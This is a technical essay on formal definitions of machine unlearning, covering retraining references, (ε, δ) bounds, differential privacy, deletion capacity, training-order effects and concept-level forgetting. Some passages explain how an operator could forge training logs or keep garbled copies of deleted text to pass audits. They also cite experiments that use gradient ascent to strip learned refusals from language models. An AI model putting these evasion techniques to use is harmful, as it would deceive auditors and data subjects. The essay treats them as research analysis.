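# Formal definitions of machine unlearning beyond individual training examples

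## Forgetting defined by retraining without the deleted examples

Machine unlearning means modifying a trained model so that some of its training data no longer affects it. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015, and privacy law supplied most of the early motivation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but a model trained on a database row still carries its influence after the row is deleted. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company behind a photo storage app to delete both the data of users who had left and the models it had derived from that data. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) calls the case a potential landmark.

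The list of things people want removed has since grown. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) includes copyrighted text, outdated knowledge, toxic content and dangerous capabilities. Few of these correspond to a clear set of training examples, but the standard definition of unlearning starts from such a set.

### The retrained reference model

A training algorithm A takes a training set D of n examples and returns a model, which here means a list of d numbers (its parameters, or weights). The forget set F contains the examples someone has asked to delete, and the retain set D∖F contains the rest. Training from scratch on the retain set gives the retrained reference model. An example-level unlearning algorithm U takes the existing model and the forget set and should produce a model that matches the reference, preferably with much less time and money than retraining, which can take weeks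 and cost millions of dollars for a modern model.

"Matches" needs a careful definition because training is random. Random seeds set the starting weights and the order in which the algorithm processes the data, so two runs on the same data end at slightly different weights. The reference is therefore a probability distribution over models. The right result of a deletion is fairly obvious for a deterministic learner, but Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Making AI Forget You* that nobody had yet defined it for a randomised one.

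Exact unlearning, the strictest definition, requires the output of U to have the same distribution as A(D∖F) for every training set D and every forget set F. This is sometimes practical. SISA, for example, splits the training data into N separate shards, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. To delete an example, the operator retrains only the model whose shard held it, which takes roughly 1/N of the compute needed to retrain them all. Liu worries that large models benefit from training on all their data together, which sharding prevents.

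Exactness is a property of the unlearning procedure and cannot be determined from a single model. If all the points in a dataset lie on one straight line, removing a point does not change the fitted line, so it is impossible to tell from the line alone whether a point was deleted. Liu points out that because two different datasets can yield the same model, auditors may be unable to prove anything about deletion by inspecting the weights.

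Under this definition, unlearning removes only the extra knowledge that the model gained from the particular examples in the forget set, so the model need not fail on them. If one cat photograph is deleted from a collection of thousands, the reference model will still recognise the cat in it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the unlearned model should too. Critics therefore charge that the guarantee leaves concepts untouched.

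### What ε and δ bound

Identical distributions are usually too much to ask of a large model. Ginart and colleagues proposed a relaxation in which the two distributions need only be close, and Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, took it up. In the form now standard, U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every training set D, every permitted forget set F and every set W of possible models,

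Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ W] + δ

and

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ W] + δ.

W can be thought of as a test that an observer might run on the weights, which the model passes if its weights lie in W. The parameter ε limits how much the probability of passing can differ between the two procedures. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, a model from one procedure is at most about 10.5% more likely to pass any given test than a model from the other. With ε = 1 it can be up to about 2.7 times as likely to pass, and with ε = 10 about 22,000 times, which is hardly a guarantee.

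An event that could never happen under retraining may still happen after unlearning, with probability up to δ. For example, an operator who usually retrains but returns the original model unchanged with probability δ satisfies the definition with ε = 0. So δ has to be tiny, because a δ of 0.05 would let the operator return the original model one time in twenty.

Both inequalities are necessary. Suppose retraining yields one of three models with equal probability, while the unlearning algorithm always returns the first. With ε = 1.1, e^ε is just over 3, so the first inequality holds. The second fails for any small δ because the unlearning algorithm never returns the other two models. An observer who sees one of those two knows that the unlearning algorithm did not produce it.

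Closeness can also be measured in other ways. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define it in general form using a distance between two distributions and a tolerance, where the distance may compare either weights or behaviour. The baseline is always retraining on D∖F. Testing closeness in practice takes a lot of training. In a 2023 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, entrants had to produce 512 unlearned versions of a small image classifier, which the organisers compared with 512 secretly retrained ones. By Liu's account, the retrained models scored about 0.19 on the competition's measure and the winning entry about 0.12. Simple gradient ascent, which increases the model's error on the forget set, scored about 0.06.

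### The link to differential privacy

The two inequalities come from differential privacy, a 2006 definition meant to protect people whose records are used in a statistical analysis. A randomised algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if its outputs on any two datasets that differ in one record satisfy the same inequalities. A model trained with such an algorithm has, in a sense, unlearned each of its examples in advance. When someone asks for a deletion, the operator can leave the model unchanged, because it is already close in distribution to a model trained without the record.

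The guarantee weakens with each additional deletion. Removing m records from D takes m steps of one record each, and every step can multiply the odds by another e^ε, so the bound after m steps is e^(mε). A model with ε = 0.1 for a single record gives a factor of 2.7 for ten records and 22,000 for a hundred. The allowance δ also grows, about sixteenfold over the first ten deletions. To keep a total of ε for m records, the algorithm must satisfy ε/m for each one, which requires far more noise.

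Differential privacy also guarantees more than deletion needs. It has to hide every possible change before anyone knows which examples will be deleted. It also compares arbitrary neighbouring datasets, whereas unlearning compares two runs that share a retain set. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, use this second difference to argue that an unlearning algorithm needs to hide only the deleted examples, not the retained ones.

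### A worked example with five numbers

Suppose the training set is 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the "model" is the mean of these numbers plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ = 2. Its outputs centre on 6. Deleting the 10 lowers the mean to 5, so the outputs of the retrained reference model follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 5.

Suppose first that the operator ignores the request. An output x is exp((2x − 11)/8) times as likely under the original model as under the reference. This ratio is 1.13 at x = 6, e at 9.5, and above 8 at 14. It grows without bound, so no finite ε works with δ = 0. With ε = 1, only outputs above 9.5 exceed the limit. The original model produces such an output with probability 0.040 and the reference with probability 0.0122, so δ must be at least 0.040 − 2.718 × 0.0122, or about 0.007. By symmetry, the other inequality needs the same δ.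 Ignoring the request therefore gives ε = 1 and δ = 0.007 for this particular deletion.

An operator who kept the noiseless mean can do better by using Sekhari and colleagues' method, which subtracts the deleted number's share and rescales the result. Here that gives (5/4) × (6 − 10/5) = 5, and adding fresh noise produces exactly the reference distribution, with ε = δ = 0. Their paper takes its title from the paradox that the operator has to store information in order to remove it.

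A real guarantee must hold for every dataset as well as this one. Let the numbers range from 0 to 10. The worst dataset of five has four zeros and a ten, and deleting the ten moves the mean by 2. A differentially private release has to cover that case even when the actual data look nothing like it. Unlearning can fix the retain set at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then no fifth number between 0 and 10 could have moved the mean by more than 1. Heinzler and colleagues call this largest shift the retain sensitivity, and prove that Gaussian noise scaled to it suffices for (ε, δ)-unlearning. The usual recipe sets σ to the shift divided by ε, times √(2 ln(1.25/δ)). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01 it prescribes σ ≈ 6.2 for the differentially private release and 3.1 for the unlearning one. (The recipe errs on the side of safety, since σ = 2 was already enough above.)

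### KL divergence and mutual information

The ε in these definitions caps the ratio between two probabilities. One can instead average the logarithm of that ratio, and the result is the KL divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution Q predicts data drawn from another distribution P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. Swapping the two coins gives 0.37, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal. For two bell curves of equal width σ, it is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ², or 1/8 for the original and reference models in the five-number example. Because the divergence is an average, it can stay small even when a few rare outputs reveal which distribution they came from, which is one reason to prefer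 ε and δ where secrecy matters.

Mutual information is the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If two fair coins agree 90% of the time, their mutual information is ln 2 − 0.325 ≈ 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits. It is zero if the coins are independent and ln 2, or one bit, if they always agree.

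### How many examples can go

An unlearned model should be accurate as well as close to the reference, since an algorithm that returns the same useless model regardless of the data unlearns perfectly. Sekhari and colleagues therefore define the deletion capacity as the largest m such that, whichever m examples an adversary chooses to delete, the model's expected loss on fresh data stays within 0.01 of the best achievable.

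Exact unlearning can make a model less accurate on fresh data. Suppose a model estimates the probability of heads from 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, 500 of them heads. If 100 people who each contributed one head withdraw, exact unlearning changes the estimate from 0.5, the true value, to 400/900, or about 0.44. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems no method can delete more than a certain fraction of the dataset and still perform well on fresh data, even with access to the whole retain set.

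Below that ceiling, the number of deletions allowed depends on the method. The results assume a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl, and most assume a strongly convex one, whose sides curve upwards by at least a fixed amount. Differential privacy alone allows on the order of n/√d deletions, while Sekhari and colleagues reach n/d^(1/4). With a million examples and 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, these capacities are 10,000 and 100,000. Their learner stores the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which describes its curvature around the trained weights. To delete examples, the unlearner uses the matrix to move the weights to where the new minimum should lie (a Newton step), then adds noise to cover the remaining error. That error is of order (m/n)², whereas differential privacy alone must hide a shift of order m/n. The matrix has d² entries, or 10^18 for a model with a billion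 parameters, so the method is of little use for models that large.

Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, remove the dependence on d. Their simple algorithm starts from the old weights, minimises the loss on the retain set to high precision and adds a little noise. For a permitted error α, it can delete on the order of n√α examples, and known lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on n and α. In the paper's regression test, with 20 of 10,000 examples deleted, the differentially private method's error rose almost linearly with the number of parameters, while the new algorithm's error did not. The original proof wrongly treated the minimum of the training loss as the minimum of the loss on fresh data, but correcting this changes only constants.

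How much room is left for improvement? Very little, it turns out. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, show that the smallest achievable excess loss is of order

1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2)),

up to a factor that depends on the shape of the bowl. The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second is the price of deletion. Plain retraining pays (m/n)², so the exponential is all that a cleverer algorithm could gain. With 10,000 parameters and ε = 1 it equals 0.9998. An algorithm beats retraining substantially only once ε is well above d, and by then e^ε is so large that the guarantee has no content. Allowing δ above zero gains nothing either, in sharp contrast to differential privacy. For any ε worth having, then, the case for approximate unlearning has to rest on saved time and storage, because there is no accuracy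 to be gained.

### Forget data unlike the rest

The capacities above apply when the forget set comes from the same distribution as the rest of the data, though an adversary may choose which examples to delete. Allouah and colleagues call this the in-distribution case. In the out-of-distribution case, only the retain set comes from the distribution of interest, and the forget set can be anything, such as corrupted records or data from a very unusual user.

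A single example can then defeat the simple algorithm. Replace the 10 in the five-number dataset with 1,000,000. The mean becomes 200,004, while the mean of the retain set is still 5. An algorithm that starts from the old model is now 199,999 away from its goal and would have done better to start from zero. Allouah and colleagues prove more generally that, for a suitable loss, one forget example can put the starting point arbitrarily far from the reference. The algorithm still produces the right model, but it loses the speed that made it preferable to retraining. An attacker could plant such examples and then request their deletion.

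Their remedy changes the original training. At each step, the learner computes an update from each example and, for each parameter separately, discards the largest and smallest values before averaging the rest. Outliers then have little influence on the model, and unlearning starts near its goal whatever the forget set contains. The unlearning time depends instead on how well a model can fit the retain set. In a regression test on 1,000 examples, with forget sets of 1, 100 and 450 examples whose labels had all been shifted, unlearning without the trimming could take ten times as long. The theorem covers forget sets of at most a third of the data, so it doesn't apply to the set of 450. The remedy probably has a drawback, since trimming reduces the influence of unusual people's data whether or not they ever request deletion.

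### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Modern language models learn in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a general model, and fine-tuning adapts it to a task. The bowl-shaped losses above describe neither stage well. *Provable Unlearning in Topic Modeling and Downstream Tasks* (Wei, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives the first unlearning guarantees that cover both stages, but for a much simpler kind of language model.

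A topic model treats each document as a bag of words drawn from a mixture of r topics, where each topic is a distribution over a vocabulary of v words. The learner counts how often words occur together, finds "anchor" words that each appear in only one topic, and expresses every other word as a blend of anchors. To unlearn, the algorithm subtracts the deleted documents from the counts, keeps the anchors, corrects each word's blend with one Newton step, and adds Gaussian noise. It can delete on the order of n/(r²√(vr)) of the n training documents while its output stays (ε, δ)-close to the reference and the learned topics stay accurate.

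Fine-tuning here means fitting a small classifier on top of the topics, for instance to separate sports stories from politics. If the operator releases only the combined model, the deletion capacity rises to the order of nq/(r√(vr)), where q is the frequency of the rarest topic the task relies on. This is an increase by a factor of about qr. With 100 topics and a task that relies only on topics that each make up at least a tenth of the corpus, the operator can delete roughly ten times as many documents. The capacity rises because the operator has to hide a document's influence only where it affects the task.

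The algorithm corrects only the combination that users see and leaves the pre-trained base model as it was, deleted documents included. If the operator also publishes the base model, unlearning is as hard as before. Even if the operator keeps it private, this may not satisfy a regulator who wants the data out of the company's possession. The result also applies to topic models, which Wei and colleagues concede miss important features of modern language models, which generate text one token at a time. Regehr and colleagues still list losses that are not bowl-shaped among the open problems.

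## When deleting examples leaves the concept behind

The argument against relying on example-level unlearning to remove a concept is short:

1. An example-level guarantee requires the unlearned model to be close to the retrained reference model.
2. The reference model may know the concept behind the deleted examples, because the remaining data also teach it.
3. So a model can satisfy the guarantee and still know the concept.

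The first premise is just the definition. The second is an empirical claim that holds for only some forget sets. If the forget set contains all the data from which the model learned a concept, deleting it removes the concept too.

Where the second premise is true, though, the guarantee requires the unlearned model to keep the concept. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this using a "deletion floor" Φ, the reference model's expected loss on a deleted example. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the unlearning algorithm satisfies the (ε, δ) definition with δ = 0, then the unlearned model's expected loss on that example is between e^(−ε)Φ and e^ε Φ. With Φ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it must lie between 0.090 and 0.111. With the same Φ, an operator who wants the model to do badly on the example, with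 an expected loss of 0.5, needs ε to be at least ln 5, or about 1.6, so the model can't both fail on the example and closely match the reference.

How much related data has to remain for the reference model to do well? In Polat and colleagues' simulation, a single example was enough for most of the effect. They built datasets from 90 families of similar points plus 160 isolated points, deleted one family member and retrained. When the deleted point was the only member of its family, the median loss on it was 0.326 times the original model's ordinary test error. With one relative left in the data this fell to 0.041, and with fifteen left to 0.020. The reason is simple. If the model fits the relative well, gives similar predictions for similar inputs, and the two points have similar labels, it cannot be far wrong about the deleted point. (The simulated labels came from a smooth function plus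 noise, which favours this result.)

### Memorisation and cross-influence

Two scores measure how much a deletion changes. Feldman defined the memorisation score of example i in 2020 as

mem(A, D, i) = Pr_{f∼A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] − Pr_{f∼A(D∖{i})}[f(x_i) = y_i],

where x_i is the input, y_i its label, and f a model drawn from the training algorithm's output. It is the probability that the model predicts the label after training with the example, minus the same probability after training without it. Suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "chair". A model trained on it might answer "chair" 95% of the time, and a model trained without it 1% of the time, for a score of 0.94. For a correctly labelled cat the two figures might be 99% and 98%, for a score of 0.01.

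Cross-influence, which Kulynych and colleagues defined in 2025, is the effect of example i on the prediction for a different example j:

xinf(A, D, i, j) = Pr_{f∼A(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] − Pr_{f∼A(D∖{i})}[f(x_j) = y_j].

Triantafillou and colleagues use the two scores to sort deletions by their outcome. When both are low, the reference model makes the same predictions as the original, so the operator can leave the model unchanged. When memorisation is high and cross-influence is low, the reference model fails on the forget set but its other predictions stay the same, as with the mislabelled cat. Deletion also damages predictions on other examples only when both scores are high, and we would expect at least that damage from removing a concept.

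Each score measures the effect of removing one example, and the scores don't add up over a forget set. If the mislabelled photograph is in the dataset twice, each copy has a memorisation score near zero, because the model can learn the same label from the other copy, but deleting both still changes the prediction. So the operator can leave the model unchanged only if the forget set as a whole has little influence. Even then, equal predictions do not guarantee equal distributions of weights, which the (ε, δ) definition compares.

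Good performance after a deletion also does not show that the deletion had no effect. Polat and colleagues compared two ways of fitting the same kind of model on a database of 44,344 crystal structures. The method that predicted deleted records better after retraining also had its predictions change more for over half of those records.

Suppose a model trained with differential privacy (ε = 0.1, δ = 0) recognises cats almost perfectly and misclassifies a certain cat photograph 1% of the time. A model trained without that photograph would misclassify it at most e^0.1 times as often, or about 1.1% of the time, so the photograph's memorisation score cannot exceed about 0.001. Unlearning the photograph therefore requires no change, but making the model resemble one that had never seen a cat would take a very large change. Differential privacy lets the model learn what cats look like because it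 puts no useful limit on the combined effect of thousands of photographs.

### Deleting memorised text and retraining

Retraining a language model from scratch usually takes too much compute to serve as a test, but Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did it at moderate scale in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained GPT-2-style models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens (word fragments) of educational web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model did this for 76,648 sequences and the largest for 175,813. They deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token sequences and trained new models on the remaining text.

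The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. The share stayed roughly stable across model sizes.

Passages survive deletion mostly because near-duplicates remain in the training data. One surviving passage is boilerplate from a genealogy website, which repeats the same sentences with different surnames. Standard medical definitions and citations of study guides also survived. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text similar to a random selection of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. They found no sign that the models had composed the passages creatively.

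The researchers also tested a larger forget set that included near-duplicates, deleting any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a memorised sequence. This removed about 31% of the training tokens, and the new models still completed about 1% of the sequences. These were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. No overlap length worked well, because a long one missed near-duplicates and a short one removed much of the dataset.

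The experiment concerns exact strings, which are much narrower than concepts. If anything, this makes it stronger evidence for the second premise, because a 50-token string has relatively few near-copies, while a topic can come up in many more ways. Enlarging the forget set to cover them all is a separate problem.

A developer could also exploit the weakness on purpose by deleting a text but keeping garbled copies of it, which would pass any check that looks for long matching strings. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each and fine-tuned models on them. With about half the tokens replaced at random, even a model with 500 million parameters learned to complete the original word for word.

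### Identical models from different data

The argument so far has assumed that a model retrained without the forget set differs from the model the operator already has. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the weights cannot establish this. The previous section's straight-line example showed that two datasets can give the same simple model. Thudi and colleagues extend the point to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks.

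At each step, this training method takes a small batch of examples, computes a weight change for each one, and applies the average. Different batches can have nearly the same average. Suppose an operator has a complete log of the training run and receives a request to delete one example. For each step that used the example, the operator can search for a batch without it that would have produced almost the same change, and log that batch instead. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. It leaves the weights exactly as they were, but the log now describes a training run in which the deleted example never appeared.

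In their theorem ε is the error that an auditor tolerates when repeating a single training step, and has nothing to do with the ε of (ε, δ)-unlearning. Suppose both datasets come from the same distribution, and let σ² be the variance of the change that one example produces. Averaging over a batch of b examples reduces the variance to σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, a batch then lands at least ε away from the average change with probability at most

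q = σ²/(bε²).

Two batches therefore agree to within 2ε with probability at least (1 − q)². If the second dataset has n batches to choose from, the probability that every batch in a run of m steps has a replacement is at least ((1 − q)(1 − qⁿ))^m, which approaches 1 as the batches grow. Thudi and colleagues conclude that, however small the tolerance, some datasets have a forged counterpart that shares none of their examples, so unlearning cannot be defined by the final weights or the training log.

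The bound is weak at realistic sizes. With q = 0.1, it gives a probability of only about 0.00003 for a run of 100 steps. But an operator can search for good replacements instead of relying on chance. In tests on a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000 images, the forged steps had errors of around 10⁻⁶. The errors stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the replacements came from a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset.

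That is probably not small enough to fool an auditor, according to Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. Repeating an honest training step also produces small errors, because computers can add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. Suliman and colleagues measured these rounding errors and found that the errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who set the tolerance at the level of the rounding errors would catch those forgeries. They also conjecture that finding an exact forgery made of valid data, such as images with permissible pixel values, may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under regularity conditions, a randomly drawn data point has a vanishingly small chance of serving as a forgery.

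These replies help only an auditor who has the full log, not someone who has just the finished model, so Thudi and colleagues seem right that a company can prove deletion only by opening its procedure to inspection. They go too far, however, in calling the definition of approximate unlearning incorrect. Their objection holds against the common practice of comparing one unlearned model's weights with those of one retrained model, but the (ε, δ) definition compares distributions over many runs of a fixed training algorithm. Forging can match those distributions only by changing how training selects its batches, which changes the algorithm.

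A training log can be forged for much the same reason that a concept can survive deletion. Other examples push the weights in the same direction as the deleted one, so they can replace it in the log and can also teach the model the same things.

### The order of training

Even if the reference model is the right target, the usual unlearning methods for language models may not reach it. Most are "local", meaning they use only gradients computed on the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the result of such a method can depend on the order of the model's original training data.

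The proof concerns a linear model with more weights than it needs to fit its data. Training has two stages, on datasets A and B, and each stage minimises

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖².

This is the squared error on that stage's data plus a penalty for moving away from the weights θ_prev from the previous stage. The later stage partly overwrites the earlier one, so training on A then B gives different weights from training on B then A. The theorem assumes the data come from continuous distributions, which rules out coincidental ties. It also assumes that the forget set's k inputs are linearly independent and that the test set has at least k inputs.

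Now apply gradient ascent with step size η to both models, using the same forget set with inputs X_U. The forget set's labels affect both models equally and cancel out when one subtracts one model's weights from the other's. After t steps the difference is

Δθ_t = (I + M)^t Δθ_0, where M = (2η/k) X_Uᵀ X_U.

Each step multiplies part of the difference by more than 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. For large enough t, the average squared gap between the two models' test predictions after t steps is at least c(1 + ρ)^(2t), where c and ρ are positive constants. If ρ is 0.1 and c is 0.01, this lower bound exceeds 1 after 25 steps. If two models are both within a squared distance τ of the same reference, the squared distance between them is at most 4τ. Once the gap exceeds 4τ, at least one model must therefore be more than τ from the reference in squared distance.

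The theorem is less damaging than it appears because gradient ascent on squared error is unstable anyway. The same multiplication drives each model's error on the forget set towards infinity, so a model that continues the ascent long enough will miss the reference whatever its history. The practical question is whether the order makes a difference within the first few steps, before the model collapses.

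Yu and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on four datasets, covering instruction following, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three datasets kept their order. All four versions of a model therefore had the same reference model, retrained without the refusals. They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent and two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO. The table shows how much the average log-probability of refusing fell after one pass of gradient ascent.

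| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

The two largest models used a lower learning rate for unlearning, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and algorithm, unlearning was slowest when it came straight after the model had learned the refusals. In the last version of Qwen 14B, gradient ascent even made refusals more likely. In the two largest models, the effect on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. The study did not measure distance to a retrained model, but the four versions share a reference and ended up far apart, so most of them cannot have matched that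 reference.

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a refusal and two differently worded compliant responses to each of 40 unsafe requests, then unlearned one of the compliant wordings. In four of the six possible training orders, only that wording became unlikely. In the other two, where the model had learned that wording first, the alternative wording also became less likely, which is closer to forgetting the behaviour. The experiment covered only one model and 40 requests, but it suggests that the same algorithm and forget set can remove either a phrase or something broader, depending on the order of earlier training, which the operator may not know.

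The result exempts methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for deletion during training (such as SISA), and certified procedures with greater access to the model or data. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) is a good example of an exempt method. Only a final linear layer learns from users' data. The operator stores two sums over the retained examples and uses a formula to compute the best weights from them. Deleting an example means subtracting its terms from the sums. Since sums don't depend on the order of addition, the weights exactly match those from retraining, whatever the sequence of additions and deletions. The method requires everything below the final layer to stay fixed.

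### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Researchers disagree about whether "unlearning" should mean example-level deletion. Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing what the examples represent. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would instead keep "unlearning" for deleting a specified dataset and use other names for everything else.

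The main reason Yoon and colleagues give is that a concept, unlike a forget set, is not a definite target. "Forget Stephen King" could refer to the author's life, the novels, quotations from them or the film adaptations. Forgetting how to build bombs might or might not include forgetting general chemistry. Someone has to choose what to include, and they regard that choice as a matter of policy. They would name these other goals after what the methods do: suppression if a method makes certain outputs less likely, editing if it replaces one fact with another, and alignment if it trains the model to refuse.

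They also think the loose usage has distorted evaluation. Many benchmarks score a model higher for failing to reproduce the expected answers, so a model that refuses every question gets an excellent score. A retrained model would often give partly correct answers, so the refusing model may be further from this reference than a model with a worse score. Conversely, Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a test of whether the forget set was in the training data may find no trace of it even though the model retains the concept.

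One argument for the narrow definition is that it sometimes requires more than making a model refuse to answer. Suppose a company trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by a competitor's model, and its general mathematical ability improves. Training the model to refuse the original questions would leave that improvement intact. To match a model retrained without the data, it must also lose the improvement on new problems. The second premise of the opening argument fails in this case because a model would not learn the ability from the remaining data, so example-level unlearning removes something much broader than the examples.

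Yoon and colleagues accept the argument. They say that if the remaining data contain the same information, a correctly unlearned model should be able to output it, and anyone who wants the model to withhold it anyway is asking for something other than unlearning. The disagreement is therefore more about what should count as unlearning than about what example-level deletion achieves.

But they separate data from policy too sharply. Once someone has decided what a concept includes and listed every training example that contains it, retraining without those examples is as definite a standard as any other. Choosing the concept's boundary takes judgement, but so does deciding which near-duplicates of a text belong in its forget set. Yoon and colleagues are willing to keep "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers such as "data" and "behaviour", if each comes with an explicit guarantee. Triantafillou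 and colleagues object that such labels may describe either the procedure's input or its result. Deleting a list of data can change nothing, spoil one prediction or remove an entire concept. A qualifier avoids this ambiguity if it specifies which examples the reference model was trained without.

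## Retraining without any example of the concept

Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a definition that does specify them. Let C be the full concept set, meaning every training example that carries the concept, and let the forget set F contain some representative members of C. With D, A and U as before, an algorithm removes the concept if

U(A(D), F, D) ≈ A(D∖C), where F ⊆ C ⊂ D,

and ≈ means that the two distributions over models are indistinguishable. This is the goal for which they reserve the word "unlearning". They leave the measure of closeness open, but the (ε, δ) inequalities would serve, with D∖C in place of D∖F.

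This definition differs from example-level unlearning only in its reference model. The algorithm gets the same inputs, but it has to match a model trained without any example of the concept, including examples those inputs don't identify.

Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a dataset of shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three shapes still gets the circles right, because the dataset has several others, but it gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. A model retrained without any circles or stars gets every circle and star wrong and everything else right. They say this last result is an assumption made for the illustration, and real models often violate it.

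The two goals coincide when F = C. People who modify a language model often lack its training data, so their forget set may consist of texts the model never saw, and the definition would need to be broader to cover this case. Under either goal, the dependence on training order described above still affects methods that use only gradients on the forget set.

### One forget set, three concepts

The algorithm has to infer the concept C from the forget set F, but F does not determine C. For example, if F is 50 pictures of airplanes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs 32 pixels wide, at least three concepts fit it.

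| Concept | What else belongs to C | What the reference model can still learn about |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes in tiny, CIFAR-style pictures | The other tiny airplane pictures | Airplanes in sharp photographs |
| Airplanes | Every picture of an airplane | Helicopters |
| Aircraft | Helicopters, gliders and balloons too | Birds |

*Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) deliberately aims for the first reading, though it may seem perverse. After the procedure, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, could no longer retrieve airplanes from CIFAR-10 but still retrieved them from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The paper counts this as precise forgetting, but someone who wanted the model to forget airplanes altogether would consider it a failure.

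No algorithm can satisfy the definition for two of these concepts at once unless their reference models are close to each other. Let ε have its meaning from (ε, δ)-unlearning, with δ = 0. If the output of U is ε-close to both references, then for every set W of models

Pr[A(D∖C₁) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ W] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[A(D∖C₂) ∈ W].

Let W be the set of models that recognise an airliner in a sharp photograph. If retraining produces a model in W 90% of the time under the first concept and 10% of the time under the second, then e^(2ε) must be at least 9, so ε must be at least about 1.1. The problem is that the guarantee depends on C, but the algorithm does not take C as an input.

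Triantafillou and colleagues concede that F does not determine the concept when it is smaller than C. That alone does not make the task impossible, since ordinary learning also has to infer a general rule from a finite sample. But a learner usually gets examples of what falls outside the rule. Here the retain set mixes the rest of C with everything that should stay, with no labels to tell them apart. Whoever wants a concept removed therefore has to supply more information, such as a description of the concept or examples that resemble it but that the model should keep.

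Some abilities have no sensible C to describe. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities such as edge detection, which a model could learn from almost any photograph. Retraining without any example that teaches edge detection would mean retraining with almost no photographs.

This problem is milder for narrower abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that some text makes a model better at medicine without containing medical knowledge. If C includes only text that contains medical knowledge, the reference model may keep some medical ability. If C includes all text that makes a model better at medicine, it could cover much of the dataset, because ordinary English prose also helps a model read a medical paper. A definition whose target is a probability distribution doesn't require listing C, but someone still has to choose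 the distribution.

### What a model knows about a class it never saw

In class unlearning, the forget set contains every training example with a certain label. If the concept is just the label, then F = C, and researchers can retrain an image classifier without F and examine this reference model directly. Many evaluations skip this step and give the best score to zero accuracy on the forgotten class.

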